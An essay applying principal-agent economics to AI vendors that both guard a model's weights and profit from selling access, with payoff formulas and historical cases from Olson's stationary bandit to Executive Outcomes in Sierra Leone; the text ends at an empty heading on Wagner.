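# Incentive conflicts when a vendor both secures and profits from a dangerous technology

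## The two roles and the argument that they conflict

The owner of a dangerous asset can hire an outside firm to guard it. Most guards work for a wage or a fixed fee, but some are paid from what the asset earns. For example, a security company might protect a mine in return for the right to dig there, and a cloud company might host a powerful AI model and keep part of what customers pay to use it. Such a firm must keep the asset restricted, but it makes money when more people use it. Economists have a well-developed theory of how people behave when they act for others but have their own incentives, and most of it applies here.

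Suppose a company, the owner, has trained a powerful AI model but does not want to run data centres or look for customers. It hires a second company, the vendor, to keep the model safe, run it and sell access to it. The vendor collects what customers pay, keeps 20% as its revenue share and passes the rest to the owner. Real contracts can work much the same way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill their own customers for Anthropic's Claude models, keep a fee and pass on the remainder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

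As guard, the vendor has two different jobs. One is custody, which means protecting the asset from theft, copying or damage. Here the asset is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why protecting them matters. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and know-how on a scale that few can afford (RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra). A thief with the finished weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, meaning its basic design, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. From then on nobody can restrict or watch what the thief does. A single firm can at least take on custody, because it can gather the weights on secured servers.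 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads.

The other job is use control, which means deciding who may use the model and for what, watching that use, and stopping it. Even perfect custody does not prevent a paying customer from asking the model for help with a cyberattack, because nothing has been stolen. RAND treats misuse through legitimate access separately from theft of weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) covers both custody and use control for firms that supply computing power to AI developers. It describes four capacities for such a firm: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Securing is custody, verifying who a customer is and cutting off one who breaks the rules are use control, and records help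 with both. These capacities apply only loosely here, since the customers in the paper are mostly AI developers and not people buying access to a finished model. Below, oversight means custody and use control, together with finding and reporting failures in either.

### Principal, agent and hidden effort

The economist Ross gave an early formal statement of the problem in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). In an agency relationship, one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. In the running case, the vendor is the agent and the owner is the principal. The agent picks an act *a*, chance determines the state of the world *θ*, and the two together produce a payoff *w(a, θ)*. The parties agree beforehand on a fee *f(w)* that depends on the payoff. The agent picks the act that gives it the best expected result under that fee. The principal anticipates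 this and looks for the fee that will leave it best off given the agent's response.

If the principal could observe the agent's act, it could order the one it wanted. Ross attributes the problem to the difficulty of monitoring, which may be possible in principle but cost more than it is worth. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, adds that the problem arises only if the outcome depends partly on chance, because otherwise the principal could infer the act from the outcome.

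Both conditions plausibly hold for the vendor. The owner cannot easily see how carefully the vendor's staff read the access logs, and the outcome reveals little about their care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful vendor has a 1% chance of losing the weights each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careless vendor would still have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a theft, compared with 99% for the careful one. Ten years in a row without a theft would be only about one and a half times as likely with the careful vendor as with the careless one.

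Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to do less or worse than it agreed because nobody can fully see its effort. The phrase comes from fire insurance, which, as Arrow notes, makes policyholders less careful and even creates a motive for arson. He prefers the term "hidden action" and distinguishes it from a related problem, hidden information, in which the principal may see what the agent does but not what the agent knew at the time. Hidden information is common in use control. For example, the owner can see that the vendor approved a customer but not the odd payment details the vendor saw beforehand, so it cannot tell whether the approval was sensible.

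*Moral hazard* has since become a standard way to think about AI bought from outside providers. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) applies it to organisations that outsource AI tasks, using a model in which quality is measured at each step and the user can end the contract. Oversight is harder to buy on those terms, because users notice bad answers within a day but may not discover lax oversight until after the damage is done.

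### Vendor, owner and public

The vendor gets 20 cents of each dollar of sales, less its own costs and whatever it loses if something goes wrong. The owner gets 80 cents, less its own losses. People outside the contract, called the public here, get none of the revenue and bear the outside harm, which is the damage that theft or misuse does to them.

The owner can't be counted on to be more cautious than the vendor, because it also profits from every sale and keeps four times as much. Suppose a customer with a doubtful background offers $10 million a year, of which the vendor would keep $2 million and the owner $8 million. Say the expected outside harm (the chance of misuse times the damage) is $20 million, the owner expects to lose $5 million in other business if the customer turns out badly, and the vendor expects to lose $1 million. Leaving running costs aside, the owner comes out $3 million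 ahead and the vendor $1 million ahead, so both accept. The vendor has fully served the owner's interests, but the expected harm to outsiders is twice what the customer pays.

If the owner's expected loss rises to $9 million, perhaps because a scandal would damage its other products, the owner would rather turn this customer away. The vendor's own expected gains and losses have not changed, so it still prefers to accept, which is now against the interests of both the owner and the public.

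In this second version, the owner's and vendor's interests conflict because the vendor's revenue share gives it 20% of the gains and none of the losses, not because of the size of its cut. Ross showed that an agent will choose what the principal wants if the fee gives both the same attitude to every risky payoff. A flat 20% of both gains and losses would do that for two parties who care only about average results and have no private costs.

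Arrow brings the public into the analysis by treating society as the principal and a polluter as the agent, because society cannot fully monitor what the polluter does. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), drawing on older work on agency, lists collusion between principal and agent against third parties as one form of conflict of interest. The example of the $10 million customer doesn't require collusion, since each firm can pursue its own financial interests without conspiring with the other. RAND makes a related distinction between the commercial motive for securing models, which has always existed, and the security and interests of the broader public.

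Whether the vendor has a conflict of interest with the public depends partly on the definition. The legal scholar Anne Peters holds that conflict of interest is a problem only in fiduciary relationships, where one party has taken on a duty to act for another. On that view, the vendor has such a duty to the owner but, unless some law creates one, none to strangers. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, an economics textbook unit, uses the term for any interaction in which one party can gain more only if another does less well, which includes the public. The choice of definition doesn't change anyone's incentives, but it matters for what can be done about them, because only the owner has a contract to sue on.

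### Bribes, client-paid auditors and self-policing

Bribery is the easiest of the neighbouring conflicts to distinguish from the vendor's. A bribed guard breaks a duty in return for a payment the owner doesn't know about, whereas the vendor's 20% is in a contract the owner signed. CEBE's *conflict of interest*, an entry in a business-ethics reference work, notes that people can have a conflict of interest through no fault of their own, and that the ethical question is how they handle it. The problem doesn't depend on bad faith either. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* separates kickbacks and other plain corruption from unintentional bias, in which someone who profits from a recommendation honestly believes it to be objective. A vendor's reviewer who finds a large customer's explanation convincing may be sincere.

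The vendor's conflict differs from that of an auditor paid by the firm it audits. The auditor checks somebody else's work and has a reason to go easy on the client in order to be hired again. The vendor does the guarding itself, and it has a reason to please the customers it is supposed to screen. Both conflicts can occur together, for instance if the vendor picks and pays an inspector to certify the vendor's oversight.

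The most similar case is a developer that polices its own product without an outside vendor. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. RAND points to the safety policies that several AI companies have published, in which each company sets its own commitments. This arrangement involves only the firm and the public, because the developer delegates nothing. Hiring a vendor adds a second firm with its own finances and a contract that can be written well or badly. The vendor doesn't necessarily make things worse, since a developer that sells directly keeps all the revenue and may have at least as strong an incentive to approve customers too readily. The argument below measures the vendor against what the public or the owner would want, rather than against a developer that polices itself.

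### The four premises

1. The vendor's pay rises with the access it sells.
2. Good oversight sometimes means selling less.
3. Others cannot fully see how well the vendor oversees.
4. The vendor does not bear the full harm of a failure.

So the vendor will oversee less than the public, and often the owner, would want.

The first premise depends on what the vendor earns after costs, so a 20% share of sales isn't enough to establish it. If the vendor's only income is 20 cents per dollar of sales and running the model costs it 25 cents, it loses money on every sale and the premise is false. The premise is also false if the vendor receives a flat fee, unless it gains from sales in some other way, such as charging the owner for the computing power that customers use. A reader can test the premise by checking how the vendor's profit changes when one more customer signs up.

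The word "sometimes" matters in the second premise because custody often protects income. A stolen model can draw away paying customers, and Heim and colleagues observe that large computing providers already have strong business reasons to keep clients' data secure. Sales and safety conflict most clearly in use control, since a refused customer pays nothing. Custody can also reduce sales. RAND notes that ordinary commercial use requires the model to be available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. The premise would fail if the customers worth refusing brought in almost no money, or if strict oversight attracted as much business as it turned away. It would also be much weaker if someone other than the vendor decided on every refusal and shutdown, though that person would probably still depend on the vendor for information.

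The third premise would fail if the owner could observe the vendor's work directly. Complete logs, or testers posing as suspicious customers, might let the owner distinguish good oversight from bad. Even if the premise is true, it is harmless in theory when the vendor is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average result and not about its spread. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, and Holmstrom (1979) sets that case aside because moral hazard is avoidable there. The agent can pay the principal a fixed sum and keep the whole result, good or bad, so it is working for itself and doesn't need to be monitored.

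A big vendor might be nearly risk-neutral, but taking the whole result would mean paying for a catastrophe. Harm to outsiders is not part of the payoff that the owner and vendor divide unless a law includes it. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth. If the vendor bore all the harm, hidden effort would matter much less, and if everyone could see the effort, the owner or a regulator could require it.

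The fourth premise usually rests on limited liability, meaning that a firm's assets, the law or the contract limit what it can be made to pay. The premise would fail if the vendor owed the full damage and could pay it. For some decisions, bearing a share of the damage would be enough. A vendor with 20% of the revenue and 20% of all the harm would, if it cared only about averages and had no other costs, refuse exactly those customers whose expected harm exceeds what they pay. That share would not be enough for security measures that cost the vendor money. The vendor would pay the whole salary of a night shift of analysts but save only a fifth of the damage they prevent, so it would hire too few.

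Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only a tendency. Arrow notes that models of this kind leave out professional ethics, reputation and social rewards, among other things. His example is the physician, whose patients cannot monitor the treatment and whose fee does not depend on whether they recover. A vendor whose security staff would resign rather than approve a bad customer might still provide good oversight on terms that, according to the argument, should make it careless.

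## How each form of payment changes a guard's incentives

The first premise, that the vendor's pay rises with the access it sells, is true of only some contracts. A vendor paid a flat fee of $50 million a year and a vendor that makes $50 million a year from a revenue share can have identical accounts, but only the second earns more by approving a doubtful customer.

### Flat fees, penalties and payment by volume

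A vendor paid a flat fee earns nothing extra by admitting another customer or by reading the access logs more carefully, and careful work costs money. A vendor that cared only about profit would do as little as it could without losing the contract.

Ding and Yurcik (2005), in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, modelled this problem for companies that hire outside firms to run their network security. Because the client can't see how hard the provider works, the best contract makes each payment depend on the results so far. How much a result should change the pay depends on how much more likely a little extra effort makes that result. If the client could see the provider's effort, a constant price would be best.

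The earlier figures put the chance of theft at 1% a year for a careful vendor and 5% for a careless one. A year without a theft is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely with the careful vendor, so it justifies a small bonus at most. A theft is five times as likely with the careless vendor, so it justifies a large cut in pay. This is a stronger argument for penalties than for a revenue share. In Ding and Yurcik's model, "results" are the benefits the client gets from security, whereas sales of access to an AI model depend mostly on how good the model is and how many people want it.

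A penalty for breach makes the vendor pay if the asset is stolen or damaged. In network security the penalty is usually a refund, according to *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. A refund can't exceed the fee, which can be tiny compared with the possible damage. Counterpane, a leading provider at the time, said its average contract ran from $40,000 to $150,000 a year, as quoted by Ding and Yurcik. If the vendor compensates the owner for every theft, the owner also has less reason to protect its own passwords. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that refund contracts cannot solve this problem when both sides can hide their effort. The vendor also pays only if someone notices the breach, and *Outsourcing Information Security* argues that a provider responsible for both prevention and detection has little incentive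 to do so.

Under a cost-plus contract, the owner reimburses the vendor's costs and adds a margin of, say, 10%. The vendor then has no reason to skimp on guards, but it earns as much on a dollar of useless equipment as on a dollar of useful equipment. If the reimbursable costs include the computing power that customers use, every new customer also adds to the vendor's profit.

Payment by volume can have much the same effect as a revenue share. The consultancy Everest Group describes security contracts that charge by the number of alerts the provider processes or the gigabytes of logs it takes in, and others that charge a fixed fee per device or user. More customers generate more logs, so a vendor that charges by the gigabyte profits from access. Payment per incident handled encourages the vendor to investigate alerts, which a flat fee doesn't, but the vendor also loses income by preventing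 incidents. For example, a repair that stops a thousand false logins a month eliminates a thousand billable incidents.

### Revenue shares, concessions and equity

A revenue share, a concession and an equity stake all tie the vendor's income directly to what the asset earns. A concession, such as the right to dig in the mine being guarded, lets the vendor keep all or most of the proceeds until the concession expires.

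An equity stake gives the vendor a share of the losses of the company it protects. Suppose a customer pays $10 million, but the company expects to lose $12 million of other business by serving it. A vendor paid 20% of revenue still gains $2 million from the sale. If it held 20% of the company's shares instead, it would lose $0.4 million and would want to refuse the customer. The stake also outlasts the security contract, unless the vendor sells its shares. But the vendor can lose no more than its shares are worth, and harm to strangers affects the share price only if the company has to pay for it or loses business over it.

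### The vendor's expected payoff

Most real contracts mix these elements, so it helps to have one formula that covers them. Suppose the vendor chooses how much effort to put into custody and how strict to be in use control. Its expected payoff is

*F + sR(k) − p(e)sV − L[m(k)H + p(e)T] − c(e) − d(k)*

where

- *F* is the flat fee;
- *s* is the vendor's share of revenue, between 0 and 1;
- *k* is the strictness of use control, and *R(k)* is the revenue from selling access at that strictness;
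- *e* is custody effort, and *p(e)* is the chance of theft, which falls as effort rises;
- *V* is the future revenue that a theft would destroy;
- *m(k)* is the chance that a customer misuses the asset, which falls as strictness rises, and *H* is the outside harm that misuse does;
- *T* is the outside harm that theft does;
- *L* is the part of outside harm that the vendor ends up paying, between 0 and 1;
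- *c(e)* and *d(k)* are the costs of custody effort and of use control, such as the wages of analysts and of people who screen customers.

The term *p(e)sV* is the vendor's share of the revenue it can expect to lose to theft, and the square brackets contain the expected outside harm. Under a pure flat fee, *s* and *L* are both zero. *L* is usually well below 1. ISG's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* describes contracts that cap what the security provider owes even to its own client, who typically can't recover the rest. The formula leaves out running costs and assumes the vendor cares only about averages.

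A little more custody effort costs the vendor *c′(e)*, where the prime marks the change from one more unit. It lowers the chance of theft by *−p′(e)*, and each point of lower risk saves the vendor part of *sV + LT*. The vendor therefore keeps adding effort until

*−p′(e)(sV + LT) = c′(e)*

Raising *s* increases the left side, so the vendor puts in more effort. This assumes that the vendor takes the cheapest and most effective precautions first, so that each further unit of effort cuts the risk by less. Differentiating the condition gives the size of the response, *de/ds = −p′V / [p″(sV + LT) + c″]*. It is positive because *p′* is negative and the other terms are not.

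Stricter use control costs the vendor *d′(k)* in staff and *−sR′(k)* in lost commission, and it saves *−Lm′(k)H* in payments for misuse. The vendor stops where

*−Lm′(k)H = d′(k) − sR′(k)*

As long as stricter rules reduce sales, so that *R′(k)* is negative, a larger *s* increases the right side and the vendor stops tightening the rules sooner. A larger share therefore improves custody but makes use control laxer. The two efforts don't interact in this formula, though they would if the same staff had to do both.

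Stricter rules don't always lose sales. A bank might prefer a service that keeps fraudsters out, in which case some screening brings in business and revenue rises with strictness before it falls. A vendor that pays for no outside harm (*L* = 0) picks the strictness at which *sR′(k) = d′(k)*, where revenue is still rising. A larger share then makes the vendor stricter, but only up to the level that earns the most revenue. A revenue share can therefore motivate a vendor to put more effort into screening, but not to turn away customers who are commercially worth having.

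*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that earns money from sales and labels sellers as good or bad. The platform profits most when it labels every good seller correctly. Labelling some bad sellers as good drives out some honest sellers, but the extra sales can more than make up for the loss, until the labels become so unreliable that the market itself is at risk. Under some conditions, perfectly accurate labels are just as profitable. *R(k)* would behave roughly this way if customers could tell when the vendor's screening had become worthless. The model is less useful when the victims of poor screening never buy anything from the platform.

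The derivation also holds *s* fixed. In *Insight into China's Economically Motivated Adulteration Risk* (2023), an online marketplace takes a share of what food sellers earn and can demand heavier penalties for adulteration than the law requires. Heavier penalties may reduce sales, but the marketplace can adjust its share, so its profit doesn't necessarily fall. It still wants the heavier penalties only under one particular combination of conditions. A vendor with enough bargaining power to renegotiate its share might likewise accept stricter rules in exchange for a larger one.

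### What the public would choose

The socially best level of custody effort takes every gain and loss into account in full, whoever bears it. It satisfies *−p′(e)(V + T) = c′(e)*, and the vendor reaches it only if *s* and *L* both equal 1. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) derives the liability half of this result for social media platforms. A platform that must pay a fine after a harmful event makes the socially best effort only if the fine equals society's entire loss, because the platform's own costs and benefits then match society's. The paper gives reasons to doubt that regulators could set such a fine for disinformation, where the damage is hard to estimate in advance and trace back to the platform.

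Decisions about customers depend on the ratio of *L* to *s*, and if screening costs almost nothing, equal shares of any size give the right incentive. A vendor with 20% of revenue and all of the harm would be too strict. It would refuse a customer who pays $10 million and brings $5 million of expected harm, because it would gain $2 million and lose $5 million, even though the sale is worth making. A flat fee with penalties makes the vendor stricter still, since it risks a penalty on every sale and gains nothing from any of them.

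### A doubtful customer and a stolen model

Suppose the customer in the earlier example, who offers $10 million in fees, has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $20 million. Suppose also that the fees are the whole benefit of the sale, and ignore any losses to the two firms' other business. A vendor with a 20% share of the fees gains $2 million by selling. It expects to pay *L* times $20 million, so it refuses only if *L*, the share of the harm it bears, is more than 10%. With a 40% share of the fees, it would refuse only if *L* were more than 20%.

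Suppose $1 million of custody work would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points, and a theft would destroy $500 million of future revenue. If the owner kept all that revenue, the work would be worth $10 million to it. The work is worth $2 million to a vendor with a 20% share, so the vendor does it and gains $1 million after expenses. The work is worth nothing to a vendor on a flat fee without penalties.

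If the theft would also do $10 billion of outside harm, the same two points are worth 2% of $10.5 billion, or $210 million, to everyone together. They are still worth only $2 million to a vendor that pays for none of the outside harm. This vendor still does the work because it costs only $1 million. If it cost $3 million, the vendor would skip it, and the added expected loss to everyone would be 70 times what the vendor saved.

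The table applies each form of payment to the same two decisions. The vendor pays nothing for failures except the refund. The cost-plus contract has a 10% margin and reimburses $4 million of computing power for the new customer.

| Form of pay | Vendor's gain from admitting the customer | Value to the vendor of the $1m custody work, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | nothing | nothing |
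| Cost-plus | $0.4m | $1.1m, even if the work is useless |
| Pay per incident | more fees if the customer sets off alerts | fewer fees if the work prevents alerts |
| Refund of a $5m fee after a theft | nothing | $0.1m |
| 20% revenue share | $2m | $2m |
| Concession without royalties | $10m | $10m, if it lasts long enough |
| 20% equity stake | $2m, less a fifth of any loss to the owner | $2m, plus a fifth of any other loss the owner avoids |

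Apart from cost-plus, the contracts that make the custody work worth doing also reward the vendor for admitting the customer. A large enough penalty for theft would make the work worth doing without giving the vendor a stake in sales. If the vendor owed more than $50 million after a theft, cutting the risk of theft by two percentage points would be worth more than $1 million to it. The $5 million refund is a tenth of the $50 million needed.

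### Olson's stationary bandit

There is a good argument that a share can make even a thief a useful guard. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) draws it from 1920s China, where warlords taxed the people in their territories heavily and kept much of the money. Most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down can do better by regularly taking part of what people produce and keeping other thieves away, because he collects more when people produce more.

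Olson calls this an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's output that gives its holder a reason to make the society productive. He calculates that a ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will pay for public goods, such as peace and order, until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to that income, one of which comes back to him. Beyond that point he would get back less than he spent, even though his subjects would still gain.

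*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, reprinted from a 1996 article) turned the argument into a formal model. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001) restates it briefly. An autocrat chooses a tax rate *t* and public-goods spending *G* to maximise *tY − G*, where *Y* is total output. He stops spending when the last dollar adds *1/t* dollars to output. If taxes didn't discourage work and he cared only about society's net product, he would keep spending until the last dollar added only one dollar to output.

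The vendor's custody decision has the same form. If the vendor pays for no outside harm and we measure effort in dollars, its stopping condition becomes *−p′(e)V = 1/s*. A vendor with a 20% share therefore pays for every precaution that saves at least five dollars of expected revenue per dollar spent. The owner would want more than this, but it includes the precautions with the highest returns, while a flat fee without penalties gives the vendor no financial reason to pay for any. Olson makes a similar point about autocrats, whose subjects gain enormously from even minimal public order. With a share, the vendor also loses its part of the revenue automatically, so the owner doesn't have to prove in court that the vendor was careless.

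Equity also fits the theory. Olson compares an autocrat with a ruling majority whose members earn their own living in the economy they tax. If both take a third of national income in taxes and the majority also earns a third of it in the market, a three-dollar fall in income costs the autocrat one dollar and the majority two. The majority therefore stops raising taxes earlier. Azfar and McGuire explain that a group with a wide enough stake takes nothing extra for itself and treats everyone else as well as it treats its own members. A vendor that owns part of the owner's business moves some way in that direction, but only towards the owner's interests.

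Evidence from eastern Congo suggests that armed groups provide protection where they can collect a share in taxes. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, compiled yearly data on armed groups in 650 places from 1995 on. In 2000, demand from electronics makers pushed the price of coltan, a bulky mineral that miners can't hide, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups set up illegal customs posts at coltan mines and protected them. When the price of gold rose later, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, because gold is easy to hide and hard to tax at the mine.

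That supports the custody half of the derivation, though the people under protection weren't always better off. Household welfare improved when the group was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not when it came from outside. The share gave all of these groups a reason to provide protection. Whether that protection did much good seems to have depended on something else, perhaps the group's concern for the local population.

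### Contracts that end

An encompassing interest restrains a ruler only if he expects to keep it. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to be gone in a year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its total value, which makes him a roving bandit again. The formal model leaves this problem out. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, describes the ruler in his version as keeping power indefinitely and notes that the analysis has no explicit time dimension.

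*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested the point on the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group with a record of extreme brutality in Congo. By 2009 the group was running a large chiefdom there more or less as a state. It collected about $500 a year in poll taxes from each village, six times what it made from pillage. An operation by 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers then stopped the group from taxing those villages but did not destroy it. Its pillaging rose by 350% in those villages and did not change elsewhere. The exact percentage is less reliable than the direction, because pillaging started from a low level and there are only 36 yearly observations of these villages from before the operation. The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), adds that negotiating with rebels did not have the same effect,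 which suggests that how an arrangement ends also matters.

A vendor has less room for this than a rebel group, since courts can enforce its promises and nobody can enforce an autocrat's. But in its last years it can put off security upgrades, or approve customers whose misuse will come to light after it has left. Suppose the $500 million of future revenue arrives at $50 million a year over ten years, and a theft would wipe out all of it. A vendor with a 20% share and two years left on its contract has only $20 million at stake, so cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth $0.4 million to it, and it won't spend the $1 million. It would need five years left to break even. A good chance of renewal would lengthen its horizon, much as Olson thinks the prospect of a dynasty makes a king more careful with his country.

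### Harm outside the taxed domain

Feng Yu-hsiang had a reason to stop other people from murdering his subjects because his subjects paid him taxes, but most victims of a stolen AI model would pay the vendor nothing. In the theft example, the vendor's 20% share gives it a $100 million interest in preventing a loss of $10.5 billion, which is less than 1% of the total. By Olson's reciprocal rule, it would stop spending on custody at the point where another dollar would still prevent $105 of expected loss. The vendor's incentives are therefore closer to those of the lobbies in Olson's essay than to Feng's. Olson writes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, and has a reason to stop seeking favours only when they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby wins.

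The comparison with a ruler is even weaker for use control. A ruler's protection makes his domain more productive, but a vendor loses revenue with each customer it refuses. A share encourages refusal only if misuse would destroy later sales, for instance because a government shuts the service down after a disaster. The payoff formula leaves this possibility out. If the $10 million customer's 2% chance of misuse also put the whole $500 million of future revenue at risk, the vendor would expect to lose $2 million, exactly what it gains from the sale. It would refuse the customer even without liability if more revenue were at stake, but with less it would sell, whether the harm to outsiders was $1 billion or $100 billion.

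## Protecting an asset and restricting its use

According to the payoff formula, a revenue share makes a vendor guard the asset better and screen its customers less. The screening result relies on the second premise, that good oversight sometimes means selling less. How much oversight costs a vendor depends on the business.

### An armoury guard paid by the rifle

If an army pays an armoury guard $20 for every rifle he issues against a permit, a burglar who steals ten rifles costs him $200 in future fees. He therefore checks the locks every night and might even buy a better padlock with his own money. Then a stranger hands him a permit with a smudged stamp. Phoning the issuing office takes 15 minutes, and the guard loses his $20 fee if the permit is forged, but he loses nothing if he skips the call and the stranger robs a bank with the rifle. His commander counts the rifles and permits each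 evening but can't tell whether he phoned.

The guard has a reason to lock up his rifles because he has a limited number of them. If the army replaced stolen rifles the next morning, a burglary would cost him nothing, and he would have no financial reason to lock the door. An AI vendor is closer to this second situation, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The vendor loses money only if the copy draws customers away or the theft leads someone to shut the service down. A revenue share is therefore a somewhat weaker incentive to protect things that thieves can copy.

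The more permits are forged, the more tempted the guard is to skip the phone call. If one in 200 is forged, an honest guard gives up $20 out of a possible $4,000, and a little professional pride would probably be enough to make him phone. If one in four is forged, he gives up a quarter of his possible income. A real vendor's temptation likewise depends on the share of its income that comes from customers it should refuse.

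### Holmstrom and Milgrom's model

The guard has two tasks, and his commander can measure only one of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of such jobs. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

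Applied to the vendor, a simple version of the model works as follows. The vendor puts effort *t₁* into selling and *t₂* into screening, at a total cost to itself of *C(t₁, t₂)*. The two efforts together are worth *B(t₁, t₂)* to the owner. The owner sees sales, *x = t₁ + ε*, where *ε* is random noise with variance *σ²*, and sees nothing of the screening. It pays the vendor *αx + β*, a commission plus a fixed sum. The vendor values this contract at

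*αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²*

where *r* is its dislike of risk. The last term is what the vendor would pay to be rid of the noise in its income.

The vendor increases its selling effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so *C₁ = α*, where the subscript marks the change in cost from one more unit of selling. Screening earns nothing, so the vendor does only as much as it would do unpaid, which means *C₂ = 0*. The owner anticipates both choices and looks for the commission that leaves the two of them best off together. (The fixed sum only divides the gains between them.) The answer is

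*α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]*

The term *C₁₂* measures how much an extra unit of selling raises the cost of an extra unit of screening. It is positive when the two tasks compete for the same staff and hours, and each unit of selling that the commission induces then displaces *C₁₂/C₂₂* units of screening. The numerator is therefore the value of one more unit of selling minus the value of the screening it displaces.

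Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of either effort is worth $1 to the owner and that *C₁₁*, *C₂₂* and *rσ²* all equal 1. If the tasks don't interact, the best commission is 50 cents per dollar of measured sales. If they help each other, with *C₁₂* at −0.5, it is 86 cents. If they compete, with *C₁₂* at 0.5, it is 29 cents. If they compete and a unit of screening is worth $3, the formula gives a negative commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who could freely reduce its measured results would do so under a negative commission, and in that case the best commission can be zero even when sales are perfectly measurable.

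The paper's strongest result in favor of fixed pay concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this form is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without any incentive and will divide it between the tasks as the homeowner asks. That is plausible for a person who likes the job, but less so for a vendor that cares only about profit.

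In one respect the vendor's position is worse than the contractor's. Careful work delays a house only by taking up time, but the vendor loses its commission with each refusal, as in the payoff formula. Hiring more screeners doesn't prevent that loss.

Evidence from the electronics industry fits the general idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that component makers tend to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents where they find it hard to measure each person's sales. Anderson also found that in-house salespeople were more common where work other than selling was important. Both findings concern who employs the salespeople, so they support the model only indirectly.

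### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone

In early 1995, the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) were close to Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and had overrun the mines that supplied most of the government's foreign currency. The military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African private military company. Douglas, in *Fighting for diamonds*, describes a contract for 150 to 200 soldiers with helicopter support at $2 million a month. The government had no cash, so the parties agreed to cover the bill with half the tax from a titanium-ore mine. The mine didn't reopen, and even all of its tax would have been only about $15 million a year, against a yearly bill of $24 million.

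It is less clear whether diamonds were part of the price. The mining company Branch Energy introduced Executive Outcomes to the government and negotiated the contract. The Sierra Leone TRC, the truth commission that later investigated the war, reports in *Volume Three B, Chapter One* that the government paid Executive Outcomes partly in cash and partly in mining concessions to Branch Energy. Branch Energy secured a 25-year lease in the diamond areas one month after the soldiers drove the RUF out. Branch Energy and its parent, DiamondWorks, deny the link. The Mail & Guardian mentions press reports that Executive Outcomes held a 40% share connected with Branch Energy. Douglas found close personal and professional ties between the managers, but considers a formal business link hard to prove.

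Executive Outcomes' soldiers and the army lifted the siege of Freetown within ten days, then retook the diamond fields around Koindu. We can't infer much about the soldiers' motives from this order, since a lease is worth little if the government that granted it falls. The difference in protection was clearer after the fighting, when Executive Outcomes occupied the mines itself because the army couldn't be trusted to hold them, while a local militia, the Kamajors, protected towns such as Bo and Kenema. When the company left the country in January 1997, its offshoot LifeGuard stayed to guard DiamondWorks' property. The mines therefore stayed guarded longer than the rest of the country, but this followed from the government's decision to end the contract.

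Diamonds don't become dangerous when someone buys them, so this case has no close equivalent to refusing a customer. The nearest is restraint in the use of force, which the known terms of payment didn't reward. The company's record of restraint is mixed. According to the Sierra Leone TRC's *Volume Two, Chapter Two*, the commission's database contains no allegation of a human rights violation against the company's fighters, but their helicopter gunships killed a large number of civilians in attacks on rebel bases in 1995 and 1996. Douglas reports that many people regarded the company's men as liberators, and the commission called them efficient against the RUF.

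The company's behaviour over money suggests that the mines alone did not keep it loyal. In December 1995, after the government had regained the diamond fields, the company threatened to leave unless it got a firm payment plan. It said it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million it was due. A company with a large stake in the diamonds might have been more patient about late payment, although it could also have been bluffing.

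### Wagner and the Syrian oilfields

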